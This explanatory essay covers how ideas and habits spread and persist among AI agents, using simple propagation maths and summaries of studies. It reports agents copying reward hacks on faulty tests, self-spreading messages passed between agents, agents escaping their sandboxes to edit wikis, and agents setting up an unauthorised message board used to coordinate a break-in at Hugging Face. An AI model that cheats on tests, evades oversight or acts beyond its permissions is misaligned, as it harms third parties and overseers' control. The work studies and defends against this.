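If a carrier has a probability *p* of passing an idea to each new agent it meets, the number of carriers grows only if each one meets more than

1/*p*

new agents, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out. This is the threshold *n* × *p* > 1 from the model of newcomers with several teachers, seen from the carrier's side. With a probability of 50%, a carrier has to meet more than two.

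Even above this threshold, an idea that starts with a single carrier may die out by chance. Suppose that each carrier meets three new agents and *p* is 0.5, and let *q* be the probability that the whole line of carriers eventually ends. A meeting leads nowhere if the new agent doesn't adopt the idea, or if it does and its own line later ends. All three meetings have to lead nowhere, so

*q* = (0.5 + 0.5*q*)³,

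which gives *q* ≈ 0.24. The idea therefore disappears about one time in four, although each carrier produces 1.5 new ones on average.

The experiment could not show how often this happens, because the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at every step and divided them among that step's carriers. This is a sensible way to measure *p*, but it does not show how many new agents a carrier would meet in practice. The experiment also tested each carrier's memory only once, whereas an agent that meets one new agent per session would have to keep the idea through several context wipes to reach the threshold.

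### A record that nobody opens

The place where a carrier stored an idea made a large difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this with messages that asked agents to carry out a specific action and pass the request on:

| Where the carrier kept the message | Share of carriers | Passed it on | Carrier failed to spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions file, loaded in every session | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
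| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/*p* rule, a carrier with the message in its instructions has to meet at least two new agents, and a carrier with the message elsewhere has to meet at least six. Most of this gap arises because carriers that kept the message elsewhere usually overlooked or dismissed it when they started their next session, so they never raised it. Persuasion explains less of the gap, since carriers that tried to pass the message on succeeded 71% of the time if it was in their instructions and 55% if it was elsewhere.

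Part of the gap may reflect how firmly agents had adopted the message. They chose where to save it, and an agent that put it in a minor file may have cared less about it from the start. Even so, the result supports the distinction between a record and a carrier. A team that wants to keep the testing shortcut should put it in a file that every session loads, since an agent may never open a separate note about it.

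Some carriers also forgot to pass the message on because they found a half-finished project among their files and continued with it. Agents with tasks were therefore less likely to spread the message than idle ones, as one would expect if ideas compete for attention.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked after the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the message from its own file. In the equations, the warning lowers the copying rate and raises the forgetting rate. Every session loads the warning, so it persists through the context wipes that the idea has to survive.

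Not every agent needs the warning. If a share *w* of the agents have it and meetings are random, a carrier that meets *n* agents creates *n* × *p* × (1 − *w*) new carriers. This falls below 1 when

*w* > 1 − 1/(*np*).

With four meetings per carrier and a probability of 50%, warning just over half of the agents is enough. Fewer agents would need a warning if warned agents also talked carriers out of the idea.

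The probability *p* depends strongly on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even without a warning, and the first agent in the chain refused to spread the message. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't always more resistant.

### Attempts on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a social network whose users are AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of it and tried the procedure that had produced successful messages in the chain, but none of the resulting messages kept spreading through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message. Agents that did adopt it included too little of it in their own posts to convince other agents.

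The researchers then looked at activity on the real Moltbook. They found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. This agrees with the failure on the copy, although a search for a known message could miss one whose content had changed as it spread.

Competition for attention probably contributes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. They found that activity faded over time in a way consistent with limited attention, as it does in human communities. In the models of memes on a crowded screen, competition for attention keeps every meme near the threshold between spreading and dying out, and most disappear early.

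### Does cheating last, or only the sight of it?

Agents can also pick up a habit without any request to pass it on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could also read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

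Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in most of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

In those experiments the cheat was in front of the agents when they acted, so the results show the effect of exposure. To find out whether the habit lasts, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

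| How the second problem began | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation continued | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent read only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In the first row, the cheat was no longer in the record, but the agent's context still held the whole first problem, including what it had read and submitted. The 70% is therefore evidence of memory within a single context. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank from 38 percentage points to seven. By a rough calculation, with 168 agents in each of these groups, a seven-point difference would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the notes had no effect.

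The notes may have left out the cheat, or the fresh agents may have read about it and followed the rule anyway. Either way, the habit mostly ended with the context where the agent picked it up. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* lasted longer because they included a reason to write them down.

The 32% rate means that many agents cheated without having seen another agent do it. This rate depended heavily on whether the instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, four of 68 team agents with an empty record did. The rediscovery rate in the equation for AI instances therefore depends partly on the instructions. In Vaid's setting, wiping every context would have reduced cheating by more than half but would not have ended it.

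One example was usually enough to change an agent's behaviour. With gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, 17% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, 58% when it contained one and 68% when it contained three. This favours the simple copying equation over the version in which learners need repeated exposure. If each of the three examples had worked independently, 89% of agents would have cheated, rather than 68%. Some agents, or agents on some problems, apparently resisted cheating however many examples they saw.

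In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. The agents therefore took from a teammate the idea of cheating, or the impression that it was allowed, rather than the code itself.

### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which worked on one problem over several rounds. Before every round, each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had just submitted. One agent in each network was told to cheat every time, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On one of the problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

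These percentages also measure exposure. Agents received a new view of their neighbours' code before each round, so they did not need to remember anything. Cheating did not spread on the other problem, where agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases, counting each agent once per round.

Neighbours may also influence each other without copying. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. Some agents with cheating neighbours may therefore have cheated because they saw other neighbours fail.

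When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds, instead of 30%. Timing mattered in smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. These warnings protected agents much less than the one in *Mind Viruses*, which was in the agent's own instructions before it encountered the idea and made it nearly immune.

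### Conventions with a memory of five

Some shared habits are worth keeping simply because everyone else has them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied such habits with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

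With nearly every model, the whole group used one name by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. If agents had copied each other at random once per round, a group of 24 that began with ten equally common names would have needed about 45 rounds on average to agree. The rounds may not be exactly comparable, but agreement should be faster than under random copying because agents earn points for choosing the name that others use.

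A shared name can stay in use after every agent has forgotten the interactions that established it. A longer memory should make such a convention more stable. Suppose that agents follow the majority of the interactions they remember, and that one interaction in ten shows a different name by mistake. An agent that remembers only the last interaction then switches 10% of the time, compared with 0.9% for an agent that remembers five and 0.09% for one that remembers nine. A longer memory would also make a bad convention harder to replace.

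Which name wins depends only partly on what individual agents prefer. Ashery and colleagues found that groups could favour certain names even when single agents did not. A follow-up study described in *In Search of Machine Normativity* found that interaction can strengthen an individual preference, create one where agents are neutral, or reverse it. Models of chains of learners who always pick the most probable belief also show slight preferences being exaggerated, but these models do not predict a reversal. In them, each learner learns from one predecessor, whereas agents in the naming game keep changing one another's memories.

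The game is a better test of how conventions form than of how long they last, because the same agents keep playing. If experimenters regularly replaced some agents with new ones that had no memory of earlier rounds, they could see whether the name outlasted all the agents that helped choose it.

### Names coined by agents that lived for an hour

In the early summer of 2026, something close to that experiment happened by accident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they were supposed to work. They used the wikis to leave one another answers to the test questions. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, but the wiki pages stayed readable for a median of about 15 days before the moderator deleted them.

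De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the complete edit history to reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote. They focused on 1,201 usernames, which the agents invented from capitalised pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If 20% of recent names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put it in their names.

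Older names were still on the wiki, but they had little influence on newcomers' choices. When De Marzo and colleagues fitted the last 30 names and the 30 before them together to those choices, the last 30 had a weight of 0.83 and the earlier 30 only 0.19. On 16 June, when 505 new usernames appeared, 30 names spanned less than an hour and a half.

A model in which newcomers have no preferences reproduced the pattern. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from the last 30 names with 93% probability and otherwise inventing a new one. The model produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and its most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the wiki.

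The threshold for persistence explains why these names came and went like fashions. The last 30 names contain 90 pieces in the model, and a newcomer copies 3 × 0.93 = 2.79 of them on average. A piece stays in view while 30 newcomers choose their names, so the average number of copies it leaves behind is

30 × 2.79 / 90 = 0.93.

This is just below the 1 a piece needs to maintain itself, so every piece eventually disappears, after an average of 1/(1 − 0.93), or about 14, uses. A few get far more uses by luck. On the wiki, about two of the five most popular pieces changed from one day to the next.

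### Which wordings should last longest?

De Marzo and colleagues also examined 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. Let *ρ* be the share of one form in what an agent can see. The probability that the agent uses this form is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *ρ*,

where *a* is the chance that it writes the form even if it sees only the other one, and *b* is the chance of the opposite. These two numbers represent the model's own habits, and so act as its prior.

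Applied repeatedly, the formula also predicts how long a group's usage stays different from what the model would write by default. Each time newcomers' text completely replaces what is in view, a fraction 1 − *a* − *b* of the difference survives:

| Kind of wording | Average *a* + *b* | Difference left after one replacement | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 0.09 | 91% | 39% |
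| Near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon" | 0.23 | 77% | 7% |
| Habits of typing, such as capital letters | 0.28 | 72% | 4% |

Newly coined names should therefore keep their difference longest, because the model has hardly any habit for agents to return to. On the real wiki, old text stayed on the page next to the new, which would slow the loss in every row. When one form was more common on the page an agent was editing and the other was more common in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time, so different pages kept different styles.

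The edit history does not record what agents read. Agents with the same test tended to arrive together, so some similarities between neighbours may come from the task rather than from copying. An agent built by OpenAI may put "Open" and "AI" in its name without having seen another agent do it. The coined wordings are better evidence of copying, since few agents used one they had not seen.

Habits could pass from one group of agents to the next only because the pages outlasted the agents that wrote them. *TerraLingua* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a simulated world of agents, where culture accumulated when shared artefacts combined with limits on the agents' abilities and pressure from their environment.

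### Few names spread, and their meanings move

Agents coin many names, but only a few catch on. Price and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, found this on a public social network, in simulated towns and in simpler grid worlds, across 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes one name that did catch on. Agents in one simulated world began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and soon used the term without explaining it.

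Drift alone would make most new names fail, since a new variant with no advantage seldom takes over a large group. But the names that spread were not random. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. Names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which other agents had a reason to mention.

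In follow-up experiments by Price and colleagues, separate populations of agents settled on different naming conventions. This suggests that the agents were passing names on, not just producing the names the model tends to generate anyway.

In very small groups, agreement is much more common. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether groups of agents would coin a shared name for a new concept. At least two agents agreed on a name in 20% of sessions with GPT-4o and in all sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every name that formed with either model reappeared in at least three later episodes of the same session, compared with only 43% of names with the weaker model HCX-003. Reappearing in a few later episodes is weak evidence of persistence, but the figures suggest that names are harder to establish than to keep, at least while the group stays together.

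A word can also last while its meaning changes. Lin, Chang and colleagues studied the first eight weeks of Moltbook in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026). Agents had founded a religion on the site, and the word coined there for its followers, "crustafarian", spread to more than 80 of the site's communities. The researchers tracked meanings by recording which words appeared near each other in each week's posts. Word meanings shifted nearly twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit, a discussion site for people.

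Lin and colleagues suggest that meanings don't settle because the models' weights don't change in response to what happens on the site. This can only be part of the explanation, since many agents on Moltbook run on software that keeps files between sessions. The site's newness alone probably doesn't explain why it showed no significant sign of continuity from week to week, since a Reddit forum founded in 2025 showed some in its first eight weeks. The measurements cover the general vocabulary, so they don't show whether a particular coined word kept its meaning.

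### Which studies could have seen a loss?

A study can detect that a behaviour fails to last only if agents have enough chances to lose it. For AI agents, the number of times that contexts end is a better measure of this than the number of days. As an illustration, suppose that a group has a 5% risk of losing a habit each time all of its contexts are replaced. The chance that a single group loses the habit while researchers are watching is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, where *k* is the number of replacements:

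| Study | Replacements | Chance of seeing the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid, same conversation | 0 | 0% |
| Vaid, fresh agent with notes | 1 | 5% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, longest chains | 10 | 40% |
| De Marzo and colleagues, busiest week on the wiki | about 80 | 98% |

The last row assumes that a username was active for two hours, the median on the wiki. Only the wiki lasted for enough lifetimes to reveal a slow loss, and particular names did fall out of use there, while the practice of copying recent ones continued. The ten-step chains were long enough to reveal rapid changes in content, but an idea that survived them could still be disappearing slowly. The eight weeks of Moltbook are harder to convert into lifetimes, because agents that keep files may carry a word through any number of sessions.

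One agent in each of Vaid's networks never stopped cheating, so running more rounds would not have tested whether the habit persists. In the equations, such an agent has the same effect as a note that every newcomer reads. It keeps the number of carriers above zero even if copying alone is too slow to do so. To test whether the other agents would keep the habit going, an experimenter would have to remove that agent and the code it had left where its neighbours could see it, then run several more rounds.

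## Can a behaviour return after the shared record is gone?

In July 2026, OpenAI carried out part of such an experiment by accident. It erased a message board that its agents had set up without permission, and two days later agents had started a new one. The agents that used the old board had lost their contexts long before, so no agent could simply remember it. Apart from traces that an erasure misses, a behaviour can outlast every context and file in three ways:

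- Instances with the same weights meet the same problem and work out the behaviour again.
- Training rewards the behaviour, which makes it more likely in every later instance.
- Developers train a later model on text that contains the behaviour.

### The message board that came back

The board began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal software service. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In early July their activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI replaced it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the replacement cleared the board only as a side effect, because the managers who dealt with the failure did not know how important the board was. On 8 July, agents stuck on a test of hacking skills set up a new board and then used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and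 data.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the records on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how more than 50 agents were posting on the main new board within hours of its first message. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

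Most of these agents copied the board's founder by beginning their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list that agents saw. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and more time to work on it. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over much of the work. Ordinary learning from a shared record therefore explains how the new board grew, but it doesn't explain how the board began.

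### Leftovers, rediscovery or training?

The founders might have come across remains of the old board. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that the replacement had erased all the board's messages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company took the old service's storage offline but kept it. The report also lists messages that agents exchanged in June on a second copy of the service, but does not state what happened to them, so it does not completely rule out remains.

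Two observations make leftovers a less likely explanation. The new boards stored messages differently from the old one, so the general idea came back without its details. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's repairs might have ruled out the old method. The stronger evidence is that agents started two new boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. According to Wijk and colleagues, this founder was exploring the service for other reasons when it realised that other agents could read what it wrote there.

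Later in the same incident, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain access those agents once had.

If the founders had no record to read, they worked out the idea themselves. Even a very low rate of rediscovery could have been enough. OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents, and a board needs only one founder. If each of *N* agents has a probability *v* of starting a board, the chance that at least one does so is

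1 − (1 − *v*)ᴺ.

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will start one is 63%. If each agent's chance is 3 in 10,000, this rises to 95%. Researchers who tested a few hundred agents one at a time would probably never see the behaviour.

The conditions that led to the old board also remained after it was erased. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new board.

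Training may have made rediscovery more likely. The agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI searched its training records and found rare cases in which agents without a communication tool had improvised one. It concluded that training had reinforced this behaviour and had probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to later agents. OpenAI believes the habit began in legitimate training, where agents learned to work together using a tool provided for that purpose.

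In one of the model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training therefore seems to have changed what agents did with improvised channels more than how often they tried to communicate.

Rediscovery and reward can both be part of the explanation, since reward can increase how often instances rediscover a behaviour. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the same tasks to a version of the model saved before May. If that version started boards just as often, training alongside the old board would have added little. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because their investigation did not cover how the habit originated in training. They saw only one agent's record from before the erasure.

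The habit was not tied to one service. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also used the German wikis where they coined usernames as a message board. Willison suggests that training might have stored the location of a particular wiki in the weights, so that new agents would start with it. He hoped OpenAI would confirm this conjecture. If it is correct, the weights can preserve a specific address as well as a general habit.

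Copying can be very hard to distinguish from rediscovery, even for those involved. When other agents began to answer its messages, the founder of the main board apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although they had actually followed its example.

Erasing a board removes the record of a behaviour but does not change how often agents rediscover it, so in the equation with rediscovery, the share of agents that carry it never settles at zero. After the attack, OpenAI disabled the places where agents had exchanged messages and also stopped all use and training of the model chiefly responsible and any models derived from it. In OpenAI's later tests, the software and instructions of its public products could also make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test.

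### A habit that outlived its reward

The message board case has several possible explanations, but in another, harmless case, OpenAI could trace a habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The habit came from an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. In training, a program scores a model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's finding that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures.

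The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. On average, its responses contained nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. The habit also spread beyond that personality. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded quirk, particularly when developers reuse a model's answers as training material.

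OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, they increased again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. No instance of GPT-5.5 had to read a note about goblins or see another instance mention one. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered words for such creatures out of its training data.

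### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out words that refer to a behaviour may not always stop it from spreading. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained something other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl far more often than it had before this training. A tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way.

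A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that the model that writes the lists, called the teacher, differs from the student only by a small change Δ in its weights. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

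Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including those behind its taste in animals. The calculation does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait, and it covers only one small step.

The effect also depends on the two models having the same starting weights. In the experiments, it generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. It also did not appear when a model read the lists in its context without training on them, so an AI agent should not pick up another agent's habits by reading its file of numbers. But a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a closely related model might pass on traits that no word filter can find. The students in the experiments trained on text from a single teacher, so the effect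 could be much weaker in a large, varied training set.

### What disappears when models learn from models

Text that contains a behaviour may reach a later model, but models trained on other models' output lose some of its content. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when developers repeat this training over several generations, rare content disappears first and the output becomes narrower. Researchers call this model collapse, and two papers from 2026 treat it as a case of cultural transmission.

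*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) begins with drift. Suppose a model trained on 30,000 words of text writes another 30,000 words for its successor. Even if its probability of using each word matches that word's frequency in the original, a word that appeared once has a 37% chance of being left out. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is less than 0.01%. The successor cannot pass on a word that is missing from its training text.

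Le tested this with simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first model learned from part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one learned from a mixture of its predecessor's output and fresh passages from the book. The table gives the share of the original rare words that the training text still contained after 12 generations:

| Fresh text per generation | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Rare words in the whole training text |
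|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 49% |
| 30% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |

Without fresh text, four in five rare words disappeared. With any amount of fresh text, the decline levelled off, and 10% was enough to keep about half of the words. Fresh text can bring back words that the chain has lost, and copying then preserves some of them for a while. Chance alone accounts for the losses, since a drift calculation based only on word frequencies matched the results to within three percentage points in every generation. When each model learned from all earlier texts, including the original, the chain lost no rare words.

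Larger models can also draw on what they learned in earlier training. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on a large body of text, and started each generation from the same original weights. After ten generations without fresh text, 59% of the rare words were still in use, compared with the 33% expected from drift. The weights had apparently supplied words that were no longer in the training text. The goblins returned in the same way, but here the weights preserved something useful.

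Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, asked which parts of a language disappear first. They trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on their own output for ten generations. Every generation started from the original model and learned from at most 50,000 passages. In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of their variety, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Patterns whose use depends on the situation, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic grammatical patterns. By the third generation, the models had begun to replace rare irregular verb forms with regular ones, such as "wrung" with "wringed", while "went" mostly survived all ten.

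Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started with artificial text that was already highly regular, the score ended at 0.33. Convergence to the prior predicts that such different starting texts would lead to nearly the same result.

Developers usually select which outputs to train on, and the effect depends on how they choose. When Guo and colleagues kept the 70% of passages that were most useful for tasks such as answering questions, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of the rare words were left, compared with 57% for a random half. Selecting likely text resembles conformity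 because it favours what is already common. The usefulness test probably helped because a larger model did the scoring, adding information that the chain did not have.

These models are small by current standards, and developers normally use far more human text. Still, the results suggest which behaviours could return through training data. If many projects describe the two-minute testing shortcut, a later model may well learn it. The exception for the configuration file would appear in fewer descriptions and be among the first details lost.

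### When a faithful copy is out of date

Perfect copying would not solve the problem if the facts change. If a developer reorganises the project so that the quick tests no longer catch most mistakes, a model that has learned the shortcut perfectly will give bad advice.

Le combines both kinds of loss in one equation. Let *q* be the share of facts that a line of models currently has right. Fresh text supplies a fact with probability *φ*. If it doesn't, copied text passes the fact on with probability *σ*, and the fact is still true with probability 1 − *u*:

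*q*(next) = *φ* + (1 − *φ*) × *σ* × (1 − *u*) × *q*.

If fresh text supplies 15% of facts, copying preserves 80% and the facts don't change, the share settles at 47%. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 39%. Without fresh text, it falls to zero in both cases.

To test this, Le invented 2,000 people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities and sometimes moved. Each generation of OPT-125m learned from text about them, 30% of it fresh and the rest written by the previous model. In one version, every generation started from the original weights. In the other, it continued from its predecessor's:

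| People who move per generation | Original weights: correct | Original weights: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models that learned only from fresh text were right about 53% of the time, regardless of how often people moved. Inherited weights helped most when nothing changed, because each generation added to what the last one had learned. But they also preserved people's old locations, and when 40% of people moved each generation, the models that inherited weights gave an outdated city for one person in five. The original weights didn't help because they contained nothing about these invented people.

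### Who pays for fresh knowledge?

Fresh text has to come from someone who has found out what is true. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 why copying can undermine the supply of such text. Suppose that knowing which tests to run is worth 1 to a programmer, and the effort of finding out takes away 0.3. Programmers who find out for themselves always gain 0.7, while those who copy skip that effort and gain 1 if the copied answer is still right.

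When few programmers copy, most of the answers in circulation are recent, so copying gives a higher average gain than working out the answer. More programmers therefore start to copy, the answers get older, and copying becomes less reliable. This continues until copied answers are right 70% of the time. Everybody then gains 0.7 on average, the same as if copying had never been possible. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

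Le applies the argument to people who ask an AI model and then write the text that trains the next one. Let *f* be the share of the text that comes from people who found out for themselves, and *a* the model's accuracy. If copying is perfect, then in the long run

*a* = (1 − *u*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*].

If 5% of facts change per generation and *a* = 0.7, then *f*, the share of text that has to be fresh, is 12%. It rises to 29% if copying preserves only 90% of facts. At that copying rate, *f* is 19% even if no facts change, because fresh text has to replace the facts that copying loses. If models write half of the training text, the share of people who have to find things out doubles.

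The paradox holds most strictly when learning is equally hard for everyone. If the difficulty varies, people who find learning hard gain from asking the model, while those who learn easily are no worse off. In one of Le's examples, the average gain rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

Checking answers works better. If people can verify an answer themselves at a cost of 0.05 and find out when it is wrong, the average gain rises to 0.93. Le derived these figures from equations and simulations, and has not tested them with trained models or real users. GitHub similarly has a rule that agents should check stored memories against the code.
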